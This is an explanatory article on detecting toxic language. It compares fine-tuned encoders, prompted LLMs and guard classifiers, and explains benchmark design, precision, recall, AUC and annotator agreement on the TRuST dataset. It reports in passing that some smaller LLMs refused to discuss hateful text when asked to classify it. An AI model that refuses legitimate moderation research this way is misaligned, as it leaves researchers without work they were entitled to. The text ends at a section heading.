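# Detecting toxic language: fine-tuned models, prompted large language models and guard classifiers compared

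## Toxic language and the kinds of detector

Toxic language is text that is rude, abusive, harassing or hateful. Comment sections, social media and the output of AI systems contain more of it than moderators could read, so publishers and platforms use software to find it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study one popular detector. Social scientists had also used it to measure hostility in online debate, and developers of large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, had used it to clean their training data and grade their models' output.

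To detect toxic language, a developer can train a fairly small language model on thousands of comments that people have labelled, or instruct an LLM to judge each comment. The developer can also use a ready-made product, either a guard classifier, which AI developers train to screen chatbot traffic, or a moderation service, which returns scores over the internet. Which detector works best depends on the exact task and on what counts as toxic.

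### Toxicity, target group and toxic span

Toxicity detection means deciding whether a text is toxic. The invented comment "Men are useless with small children, so keep them out of nurseries" is toxic. Target-group identification means naming the social group that the text is about or attacks, in this case men. Toxic-span detection means marking the words that make the text toxic. A human labeller would surely mark "useless" and might well mark "keep them out of nurseries" too.

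The labels vary independently. "Half the staff at this nursery are men" has a target group but isn't toxic, while "You idiot" is toxic but attacks no social group. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) combines five earlier collections into TRuST, a dataset with labels for all three tasks, and both patterns are common in it. Student annotators labelled 11,498 of its nearly 300,000 texts. About 36% of those had no target group, and 38% of the texts without one were toxic. The toxic share was 75% among texts about Black people and 33% among texts about Native Americans.

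Toxic spans are hard to mark when the toxicity is not in particular words. One of the dataset's examples of sexist language, "Men cannot be successful in teaching", contains no insult or swear word. In such cases the annotators could mark the whole sentence, and they did so in a third of the toxic texts.

### Where the definitions differ

Hate speech is toxic language that attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. The comment about men and nurseries is hate speech, while "You idiot" is toxic without being hate speech. This division is rough, and published definitions of hate speech differ on its exact limits.

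Atil and colleagues count three categories of language as toxic: hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. Hate speech includes negative stereotypes, racism, sexist language and discrimination over sexual orientation. Abusive language includes profanity, disrespectful names and psychological threats such as humiliation or constant criticism. Sexual harassment can be worded politely, as in one of their examples, "Your breasts are amazing".

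Perspective API, the detector in the survey by Hartmann and colleagues, defines toxicity by its likely effect on readers, whereas TRuST lists things a text may contain. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". An unreasonable rant with no insult in it could be toxic under this definition but would fit none of TRuST's categories. Hartmann and colleagues question whether toxic comments make people leave, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there. They also point out that the people who labelled Perspective's training data followed a looser rule than the public definition. Either rudeness or the expected effect on readers was enough for them to label a comment toxic.

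Definitions of hate speech agree more closely, though not completely. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of ten definitions, half from international and civil-society organisations and half from social media platforms. All ten combine a protected target with hostile content, but they differ on the grounds for protection. X includes age, caste and disease, while the United Nations refers to "inherent characteristics", which leaves unclear whether an insult aimed at pensioners qualifies. The American Library Association's definition depends partly on whether the speaker intends to vilify or humiliate, which is hard to establish from a single post.

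Labels depend on the labelling rules as well as the definitions. The TRuST annotators had no information about who wrote a text or for whom. They were told to put themselves in the position of the target group, but also to choose "non-toxic" whenever an innocent reading was easily available. A swear word inside a compliment was therefore not toxic, even though the same scheme lists profanity under abusive language. A team that used the same three category definitions without the rule about innocent readings could produce noticeably different labels.

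### How a fine-tuned encoder decides

An encoder is a language model that turns text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing text. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). RoBERTa is a later model of the same type. Developers first train an encoder on ordinary text without labels. For BERT, they used about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hid 15% of the word pieces at random, and trained the model to predict the hidden ones from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task through further training.

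The software first cuts the comment about nurseries into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, which represents the token and its position in the text. Twelve layers, one after another, recompute every vector by mixing in information from all the others, to the left and to the right. As a result, "useless" gets a different vector in a remark about men than in a remark about a can opener. The final vector of the classification token represents the whole text.

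A classification layer turns this vector into a decision. It holds one row of weights per label, so for toxic and non-toxic it adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to a model of 110 million. Multiplying the vector by each row gives one number per label, say *a* for toxic and *b* for non-toxic, and a function called softmax converts the two into a probability:

p(toxic) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

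If *a* is 2.0 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.82.

Before fine-tuning, that score would mean nothing, because the new weights start out random. Devlin and colleagues note that even the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Training gives the score meaning by lowering the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. With a score of 0.82, the loss is 0.20 if the labellers called the comment toxic and 1.70 if they called it non-toxic. After each small batch of comments, the training program shifts all the weights, old and new, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A few passes through the data are usually enough. Each of Atil and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments took two hours on a single graphics card.

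The encoder never receives a written definition of toxicity. It learns the annotators' criteria, including unwritten ones, only from their labels, and it learns their mistakes the same way.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and the last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags a text. The obvious choice is 0.5, but it can be set higher or lower. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also raises more false alarms.

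The same design handles the other two tasks with small changes. For target groups, the classification layer has one row per group, so TRuST needs 24 rows, including one for "no target". To add a group later, the developer has to label new texts and train the model again. For toxic spans, the developer applies a classification layer to the final vector of every token, not only the first. Each token gets a score that contributes to the loss, and the software joins neighbouring tokens above the threshold into a span. In the nursery comment, a well-trained model would give "useless" a high score and "small" a low one. For this task, Atil and colleagues used SpanBERT, a relative of BERT whose pre-training focuses on stretches of text instead of single tokens.

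### How a prompted LLM decides

An LLM writes text by predicting one token after another. A prompted LLM gets its task as an instruction, with its weights unchanged. The developer writes the definition of toxicity into that instruction, and labelled comments are optional, whereas an encoder learns the definition from labelled comments.

Atil and colleagues wrote typical prompts for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models, all since superseded. The toxicity prompt first tells the model that it is an expert in linguistic and sociological analysis. It then lists what counts as toxic, asks for a final line that reads either "toxic" or "non-toxic", and ends with the comment. The prompt for target groups lists the groups, with notes on doubtful cases, for instance that refugees include immigrants. The prompt for spans tells the model to copy out the comment with double square brackets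 around the toxic words and no other changes, or to answer "all sentence" if the toxicity doesn't come from particular words. An encoder that scores each token can mark toxic words more directly, without copying the comment.

Written definitions can be incomplete. The toxicity prompt in this experiment lists stereotyping, hate speech, racism, sexist language, discrimination over sexual orientation, threats and abusive language, but it omits sexual harassment, which the human annotators were told to label as toxic. The fine-tuned encoders could learn that category from the training labels, but the LLMs were prompted without examples and had no way to learn that it counted.

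Zero-shot prompting gives the model no worked examples, and few-shot prompting gives it a handful. Atil and colleagues tried up to six, choosing the training examples most similar to each new comment instead of using a fixed set. A developer can also ask the model to reason in writing before it answers. Girón and colleagues asked an LLM ten separate yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether the writer is quoting hateful words or endorsing them. A small decision tree, trained on labelled texts, then turns the answers into a verdict.

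There are two ways to read a prompted model's decision. The simpler is to use its written answer, which gives a label but no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Sometimes the answer is also unusable. Girón and colleagues report that some models, especially smaller ones, ignored the required format or refused to discuss hateful text at all. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor way to get a score. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes such figures as notoriously badly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often the model is right.

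The alternative is to look at the probabilities behind the answer. Before an LLM writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it might write next, and where the software exposes these numbers a developer can compare "Yes" with "No". Girón and colleagues did this as a fallback whenever an answer was missing or unreadable. *ShieldGemma* (2024), a paper on guard classifiers built from Google's Gemma models, has a formula that turns the comparison into a score:

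score = (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + *α*) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2*α*)

LL is the logarithm of a token's probability. *T* and *α* are constants that the developer sets, and raising either one moves the score closer to 0.5. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words. With *T* = 1 and *α* = 0, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and with *α* = 0.1 it falls to 0.70. The developer then applies a threshold to the score to classify the text, as with an encoder.

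The two methods differ considerably in speed. Roitman gives typical response times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised decision models, including encoders, and half a second to five seconds for an LLM that writes out its answer. He notes that the gap depends heavily on model size, text length and hardware. For a platform with millions of comments a day, speed may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

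### Guard classifiers and moderation services

A guard classifier is a model trained by its developer to label the inputs and outputs of AI systems as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one from Meta, a fine-tuned version of the LLM Llama 2 with seven billion weights. Each request to it contains the policy as well as the conversation, so a user can reword the rules without retraining the model. The probability of its first output token serves as a score. Such policies cover more than toxic language. Llama Guard's original policy had six unsafe categories, including weapons, drugs and self-harm. The category for violence and hate mentions slurs, calls for discrimination and hateful sentiment about personal characteristics. None of the six covers plain rudeness, so a model that followed this policy exactly would label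 "You idiot" as safe.

Moderation services are classifiers hosted by a provider. The user sends a text and gets back scores, but does not receive the model itself. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, is free and has thirteen fixed categories. Inan and colleagues gave several reasons why the services available in 2023 fell short as screens for chatbots, including that their policies were fixed, that users could not fine-tune the models, and that none of the services distinguished between risks from the user and risks from the chatbot. Moderation services use different types of model. OpenAI's service in 2023 was a fine-tuned relative of GPT, while Perspective API used smaller networks.

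Perspective API has been the most influential of these services in research. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports more than 1,000 partners, including the New York Times, and almost two billion uses a day in 18 languages. Users submit a text and name the attributes to score. The main attribute is toxicity; others are severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute; the sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9 for toxicity. Identity attack is the attribute closest to hate speech, but none of the attributes shows which group is under attack.

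In December 2021, Jigsaw put a new model into service for ten additional languages. It is an encoder with a scoring layer on top, much like the one described above. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues trained it on 38 million labelled comments, most of them in English (*A New Generation of Perspective API*, 2022). Unlike BERT, it has no fixed vocabulary and processes text as individual bytes. This made it less affected by disguised spellings such as "1d1ot" than the other models in their tests.

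Perspective scores are harder to interpret than they look. Lees and colleagues call the score a probability of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues reply that it corresponds neither to the severity of a comment nor to the share of readers who would object, because Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset in which exactly half the comments were toxic. Real comment sections have a very different mix. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Users also have to choose their own threshold. Many studies used 0.7, often without reporting it, whereas Atil and colleagues tested different values on part of their data and chose 0.20. A comment that scores 0.4 therefore counts as toxic in their experiment but not in the studies that used 0.7.

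### Encoder or LLM, trained or prompted

People discussing these systems tend to conflate the kind of model, encoder or LLM, with whether the developer trains it on labelled examples of the task or only describes the task in a prompt. Encoders are usually trained on the task and LLMs are usually prompted, so comparing BERT with GPT can seem to involve only one difference.

| | Trained on labelled examples | Prompted, weights unchanged |
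|---|---|---|
| **Encoder** | BERT or RoBERTa with a classification layer | Rarely an option, as encoders do not write answers |
| **LLM** | Fine-tuned LLM; Llama Guard, for its own safety policy | GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an instruction |

The fine-tuned LLM shows that the choices are separate. Girón and colleagues trained LLMs of up to 27 billion weights on the same hate speech datasets as their encoders, and in nearly the same way. Instead of having the LLM write an answer, they placed a classification layer on the vector of the last token. They used the last token because an LLM processes text from left to right, so only the final position has information about the whole comment. For the larger models, they froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation, which saves a lot of memory. The resulting model is as large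 as a chatbot but gives a score in one step, like BERT. Llama Guard combines the two choices in another way, since it was trained for the task but still takes a written policy with every request.

An experiment that compares a fine-tuned encoder with a prompted LLM varies both the training and the kind of model, so if the encoder wins, the reason may be either one. In 2025 Atil and colleagues summed up the results of their TRuST study by writing that fine-tuned models outperform zero-shot and few-shot prompting, which attributes the difference to training. In the version published a year later, Atıl, Sureddy and Passonneau (2026) wrote instead that fine-tuned pretrained models outperform LLMs, which is easily read as a claim about the kind of model. The 2025 experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because every encoder in them was fine-tuned and every LLM was prompted. Separating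 the two explanations requires testing a fine-tuned LLM on the same texts.

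## How benchmarks are built and scored

Researchers compare detectors using a benchmark, which is a set of texts with labels that count as correct and a rule for scoring the detectors' answers. Its builders decide which texts to include, who labels them and what to do when labellers disagree, and any of these decisions can favour one kind of detector. TRuST is a useful example because Atil and colleagues described its construction in detail in 2025.

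### Choosing the texts

Four of TRuST's five source datasets (HateXplain, ToxicSpans, TBO and THOS) contain posts and comments that people wrote online. The fifth, ToxiGen, contains roughly 274,000 statements that GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, wrote about 13 minority groups. ToxiGen's developers labelled a statement toxic if its prompt was toxic, assuming that GPT-3 would continue a toxic prompt with toxic text. Atil and colleagues found these labels particularly noisy. For the human-labelled part of TRuST, their annotators relabelled texts from all five datasets under one set of rules.

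Dataset builders rarely sample online text at random, since annotators would then spend most of their time on harmless comments. Hate speech can be scarce even in datasets made for studying it. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions a set of about 24,000 tweets, of which only 5% were called hate speech by a majority of labellers and 1.3% by all of them. In the human-labelled part of TRuST, by contrast, 48% of the texts are toxic, and almost two-thirds are about some social group. A non-toxic text in TRuST is therefore often a harmless remark about a group such as Muslims or disabled people, which is harder to tell from an attack than a comment about a recipe.

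Many of the toxic texts contain obviously toxic words. The annotators marked 7,065 toxic spans, but only 1,334 different ones, and the most common are slurs, swear words and insults such as "stupid" and "idiot". A detector that had learned only a list of such words would classify many of these texts correctly.

GPT-3 generated about 40% of the test texts. Atil and colleagues report 20% higher accuracy on these than on human-written texts, but give only one figure for all models combined. If this means 20 percentage points, a model with an overall accuracy of 0.79 would reach about 0.91 on the machine-written texts and 0.71 on the human-written ones. The lower figure is the relevant one for a comment section. Adding more GPT-3 text to the benchmark would raise average accuracy even if no model improved.

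### Labelling them

Atil and colleagues hired six undergraduates in computer science and data science, paid them $10 an hour and trained them in three rounds. The students first chose a target group for each text, then decided whether the text was toxic, and finally marked the toxic spans. Only three were still available for the last step.

Each text has exactly one of the 24 target labels, which include catch-alls such as "other ethnicity". An insult to a private individual counts as having no target, while an insult to a politician belongs under "politics". If a text attacks two groups, the annotator picks the dominant one, or "other" if neither dominates. A model that answers "woman" for a text about Black women is marked wrong if the annotator picked "black", although the answer is reasonable. The toxicity guidelines leave out some microaggressions, slights that a reader could recognise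 only by knowing the context, so a model that flags one also loses points.

Most labels were decided without a vote. While labelling toxicity, the students also checked the target labels. If one of them thought a target was wrong, all six labelled the text again and the majority decided. The three remaining students did the same for toxicity labels while they marked spans. Because only toxic texts have spans, this second check probably caught texts wrongly labelled toxic more often than texts wrongly labelled non-toxic. If so, some toxic texts are still labelled non-toxic in the benchmark, and a detector that correctly flags them loses precision because they count as false positives.

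Voting gives each post a single label but hides how much the annotators disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the individual labels in HateXplain, where three crowdworkers classified each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts received only hate speech and offensive votes. TRuST counts both categories as toxic, so its yes-or-no label removes those disagreements. Disagreement remains on the other disputed posts, which at least one crowdworker labelled normal.

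Some of the disagreement between annotators must be carelessness, but probably not most of it. HateXplain's annotators also marked the words that led them to choose a label. When one annotator chose hate speech and another chose offensive, the words they had marked overlapped substantially in 73% of cases. They seem to have noticed the same things but judged them differently, though Muhumuza and colleagues could not rule out mistakes with three annotators per post.

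Whether people judge a text to be toxic depends partly on their identity and expertise. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments to be more toxic than a control group did. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, describes a study in which amateurs were more likely than experts to call a text toxic. The six TRuST students had Indian, Chinese and white backgrounds, which made them more varied than many annotator groups, but they were too few to represent 23 target groups.

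The choice of annotators affects fine-tuned and prompted models differently. The same students labelled the training and test texts, so a fine-tuned encoder can learn their habits, such as which group they tend to choose when a text attacks two. A prompted LLM has only the written rules. The encoder's advantage is useful to a platform that will train on its own moderators' decisions, but it doesn't show that the encoder is better at recognising toxicity by anyone else's standard.

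The best fine-tuned encoders in the experiment labeled the remaining 287,000 or so texts in TRuST. These labels may be useful as extra training data, but they would be misleading as test data because a new model would score well by agreeing with RoBERTa, even in the roughly one case in five where RoBERTa disagrees with the students.

### Keeping the test texts separate

Atil and colleagues divided the human-labelled texts into about 10,000 for training, 495 for validation and 982 for testing. They used the validation texts to choose among seven learning rates for the encoders (the learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step) and to find the best threshold for Perspective API. If they had used the test texts instead, the settings would have been tailored to those 982 texts and the scores would have been too high.

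An LLM's training data includes much of the public web, so it can unintentionally include test examples. This is called contamination, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how it inflates scores and also warns of leaked labels. Developers who have the training data can search it for matches. GPT-3's developers, for instance, treated a test example as contaminated if it shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) calls detecting contamination from a model's behaviour alone extremely difficult.

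All five of TRuST's sources were public before GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, so these models may have been trained on the texts and their original labels, which would often match the students' new ones. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, before any of the five datasets, so their pre-training cannot have included those labels. This contamination would help the LLMs, so it cannot explain a win for the encoders. Near-duplicates could have the opposite effect. GPT-3 may well have generated several similar statements from similar prompts, and a random split can put one in the training set and another in the test set, which helps any model trained on that training set. LLMs trained after TRuST's publication may also have been trained on the new labels, since Atil and colleagues planned to release the dataset then.

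### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly, treats every mistake alike. Precision and recall separate false alarms from misses. In the 2025 experiment, a fine-tuned RoBERTa had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.82. The test set contains 465 toxic texts, or 47.35%, so its decisions must have been approximately these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
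|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | 381 | 84 | 465 |
| **Non-toxic** | 120 | 397 | 517 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the detector flags:

precision = 381 / (381 + 120) = 0.76

recall = 381 / (381 + 84) = 0.82

F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value when they are far apart:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.79

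An F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A program that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of toxic texts, which is 0.4735 in this test set, so its F1 is 2 × 0.4735 × 1 / 1.4735 = 0.64. The useful range therefore starts at 0.64. Perspective API scored below this baseline, with an F1 of 0.59 in the same experiment. The baseline also depends on the toxic share. If only 10% of texts were toxic, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.18, so F1 scores from datasets with different toxic shares are not comparable.

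Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. For *K* labels:

macro-F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1ₖ) / *K*

With two labels, the program that flags everything has a macro-F1 of only 0.32, because its F1 for "non-toxic" is zero. With 24 target labels, a program that always answers "no target" would be right for 36% of the test texts, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.02 because it scores zero on the other 23 labels. Macro-F1 gives rare groups the same weight as common ones, which is fairer to small groups but makes the score unstable. TRuST's test set has 358 texts with no target and two under "other gender", and getting those two right or wrong can change the macro-F1 by four points.

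### How much of a difference is chance

Another 982 texts from the same sources would have given slightly different scores. For an accuracy *p* on *n* texts, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.79 and *n* = 982, the margin of error is 2.5 percentage points, so the accuracy on a very large sample of such texts would plausibly lie between 0.765 and 0.815. The margins are much wider for single groups. At the same accuracy, the margin is 10 points for the 64 texts about Black people. Only eight texts are about Chinese people, so classifying one of them differently changes the measured accuracy for that group by 12.5 points.

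Checking whether two models' margins of error overlap is the wrong way to compare them when both have labelled the same texts. Suppose one has an accuracy of 0.79 and the other 0.77, a difference of about 20 texts. If the researchers had tested each model on a separate set of 982 texts, the margin for the difference would be 3.7 points, and a two-point gap would mean little. On shared texts, however, both models get most of the easy texts right and fail on many of the same hard ones, and none of those texts help show which model is better.

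A paired test, such as McNemar's test, compares two models using only the texts that exactly one of them labelled correctly. Models with accuracies of 0.79 and 0.77 could split 60 such texts 40 to 20, or 220 such texts 120 to 100. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as the first only about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second about 20% of the time. Readers cannot run this test from a table of scores, because it requires each model's answer to each text, so researchers should publish those answers or run the test themselves.

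Even a paired test accounts only for chance in which texts are in the test set. Fine-tuning the same encoder again from different random starting weights can also change its score. LLMs vary somewhat between runs too, and Atil and colleagues note that even the settings they chose to make the LLMs' answers repeatable do not guarantee that they will be.

### Thresholds and AUC

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on the threshold, so one model can look better at catching toxicity simply because its threshold is lower.

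AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, removes the threshold from the comparison. It equals the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random non-toxic one. To compute it, pair every toxic text with every non-toxic text:

AUC = (pairs in which the toxic text scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs

If two toxic texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-toxic texts score 0.6 and 0.1, there are four ways to pair a toxic text with a non-toxic one. The toxic text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. TRuST's test set has 465 × 517 = 240,405 such pairs.

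A prompted LLM that returns only a label has two possible scores, so it either ranks most pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts correctly or ties them. Its AUC is then the average of its recall and the share of non-toxic texts it labels non-toxic. Comparing this AUC with an encoder's usually puts the LLM at a disadvantage, because the encoder gets credit for ranking texts that the LLM scores the same. A fair comparison would derive the LLM's score from its token probabilities or compare both systems at a fixed threshold.

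### When toxic texts are rare

The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that a detector flags. For the RoBERTa model it is 120/517, or about 23%. On a test set that is almost half toxic, this still allows a precision of 0.76. In most comment sections the toxic share is far lower, and then the false alarms take over. If *π* is the toxic share, then

precision = *π* × recall / (*π* × recall + (1 − *π*) × false-positive rate)

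Suppose 1% of 10,000 comments are toxic. If the model catches 82 of the 100 toxic comments and also flags about 2,300 of the 9,900 others, its precision is 82 out of about 2,380, or roughly 3%. A moderator would have to read about 29 flagged comments to find one that is toxic. Recall and AUC don't depend on the share of toxic comments, so a model with a high AUC can still produce a moderation queue that is almost entirely false positives.

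This calculation assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 23%. The rate might well be lower in practice, because many of TRuST's non-toxic texts discuss social groups. But for half of the flagged comments to be toxic at the same recall, it would have to fall to 0.8% or less. Raising the threshold would lower the rate, but the model would also miss more toxic comments.

The change in the toxic share also affects calibration. A model is well calibrated if its scores match the actual share of toxic texts, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are toxic. The expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. To compute it, researchers sort texts into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the actual toxic share in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of texts in it. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only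 on how the scores rank the texts, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

A model that is perfectly calibrated on TRuST, where 47.35% of examples are toxic, would be badly overconfident in a comment section where 1% are toxic. If only the toxic share changes, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds, which are the model's odds of toxicity divided by the odds in the dataset and multiplied by the odds in the comment section. A score of 0.82 means odds of 4.56 to 1. Dividing by 0.4735/0.5265 and multiplying by 0.01/0.99 gives odds of 0.05 to 1, so only about 5% of comments with that score would be toxic.

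Disputed texts cause a different calibration problem. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain's majority labels. When the model was wrong about a post that annotators had split between hate speech and offensive, its average confidence was still 0.71. A second model, which averaged the outputs of separate classification layers for each of 106 annotators, had an average confidence of 0.50 when it was wrong about such posts. This made it more suitable for passing doubtful cases to a human, but its accuracy on disputed posts was slightly lower, at 55% compared with 58%.

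### What annotator agreement says about the highest reachable score

Two annotators who label at random will agree on many texts by luck, so researchers correct for it. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement and can handle more than two annotators. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for guessing.

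For TRuST, Atil and colleagues report an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity, 0.66 for target groups and 0.55 for spans, with partial credit for partly overlapping spans. These values seem to be in the normal range. The earlier results they list include 0.46 for HateXplain, 0.51 for another dataset and 0.64 for ToxiGen, so their conclusion that TRuST's values are higher than in previous work is too strong for toxicity. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* lists values of 0.5 for comments from Wikipedia talk pages and 0.38 among researchers who already knew a definition of hate speech. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments.

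Such values are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on how common each label is. If two annotators agree on 95% of texts, alpha is about 0.90 when half the texts are toxic but about 0.47 when only 5% are, because most agreement on "non-toxic" is then expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, discusses this effect and recommends reporting confidence intervals and patterns of disagreement as well as a single figure. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), which covers tasks where one text can have several labels, warns against universal cut-offs for "good" or "poor" agreement.

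Given the share of toxic texts in TRuST, an alpha of 0.56 means that two annotators give the same toxicity label to about 78% of texts. The best models in the experiment have an accuracy of 0.79, but this doesn't show that they have reached a ceiling set by human agreement, because a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* by simulating two annotators who labelled texts by the same underlying rule, but with random variation. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels and tested it on 100 other texts. The annotators had an average F1 of 0.58 against each other, while the model had 0.67 against the annotators. The random variation largely cancelled out during training, so the model learned the rule and applied it consistently.

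In a second round of simulations, they gave the annotators different thresholds and, in some settings, hid part of the relevant information from the model. The model's score exceeded the agreement between annotators in 46 of 54 settings, including one they consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61. The model mostly fell short when it lacked important information or made noisy decisions itself. They also found that agreement and model scores rise together, so low agreement is still a reason to expect low scores.

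When two annotators agree on 78% of texts, the highest score a model can reach depends on how the disagreement is distributed. Agreement would be 78% if every text had a clear answer and each annotator missed it at random 12.6% of the time. A perfect model would then match one annotator's labels 87% of the time and the majority vote of three annotators 96% of the time. Agreement would also be 78% if 56% of texts were undisputed and people were evenly split over the rest. In that case, no model could match a new annotator more than 78% of the time, and taking a majority vote wouldn't help. Other patterns put the limit for single annotators' labels between 78% and 87%. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) makes the same general point, that results with the same agreement score can differ greatly in reliability.

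An accuracy of 0.79 on TRuST could thus be close to the limit or well below it. The students' checks and votes probably made the final labels more consistent than one person's first judgement, which would raise the limit. The alpha value alone is not enough to determine how close 0.79 is to the limit, but publishing each annotator's labels would help, because researchers could then score the models separately on agreed and disputed texts. Muhumuza and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on HateXplain's three labels was 80% on agreed posts and 58% on disputed ones, a gap that cannot be seen in the overall figure of 69%.

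What a perfect score means depends on whether each comment has a true label. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. This makes sense when a true label exists and people sometimes miss it. But a comment that one group of readers finds harmless and another finds degrading may have no true label, and the share of people who would accept the detector's decision is then a more meaningful measure.

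Gordon and colleagues estimated how disagreement between annotators affects scores on a Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments, on which models had reached an AUC of 0.95. They estimated how often annotators would contradict themselves if asked again, used this to remove slips, and then compared each prediction with every annotator's stable opinion. By this measure, even a hypothetical classifier that always predicted the annotators' combined label had an AUC of only 0.73. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where people rarely disagree.

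## Toxicity: trained and prompted models on the same dataset

The most direct way to compare training with prompting is to fine-tune a model on part of a dataset, then test both it and a prompted LLM on the rest. The fine-tuned model usually scores higher. Its lead ranges from one percentage point, which could be chance, to about twenty, but in one recent experiment the prompted models scored higher.

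### A near tie on TRuST

Atil and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on the 982 test texts of TRuST. Their prompted models included o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. RoBERTa was the best encoder:

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.75 | 0.77 |

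RoBERTa labelled about 10 more texts correctly than o4-mini, 20 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 more than GPT-4o. Under McNemar's test, a lead of *d* texts is significant at the 5% level only if the two models gave different labels to fewer than (*d*/1.96)² texts. The table does not show how often two models disagreed. For o4-mini the limit is 26 texts, and two such different models surely disagreed on more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is 104, which would require Claude to repeat about 80% of RoBERTa's mistakes. For GPT-4o it is nearly 400, and the two models would have disagreed on only about 350 texts even if their mistakes were unrelated. RoBERTa's lead over GPT-4o is therefore probably real, though the rounding of the scores leaves some doubt. The other two leads could easily be due to chance.

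GPT-4o did worse than RoBERTa mainly because it flagged too much text as toxic. Its two scores imply a recall of about 0.88 and a precision of about 0.68, compared with 0.82 and 0.76 for RoBERTa. Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o's written answers, so they had no threshold to raise to make it flag less.

The paper concludes that fine-tuned encoders outperform LLMs at detecting toxicity. This is fairly well supported for GPT-4o and for Llama 3.1 8B, which did worse than the other LLMs, but it is not established for o4-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

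Accuracy varied far more between target groups, from 41% to 100%, than between these models. Some of that range comes from tiny groups. Most models did very well on "other gender", for example, but the test set has only two such texts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to do badly on the same groups, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Either texts about those groups are harder to classify, or both models misclassified the same few odd texts.

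### Larger gaps in Spanish and Chinese

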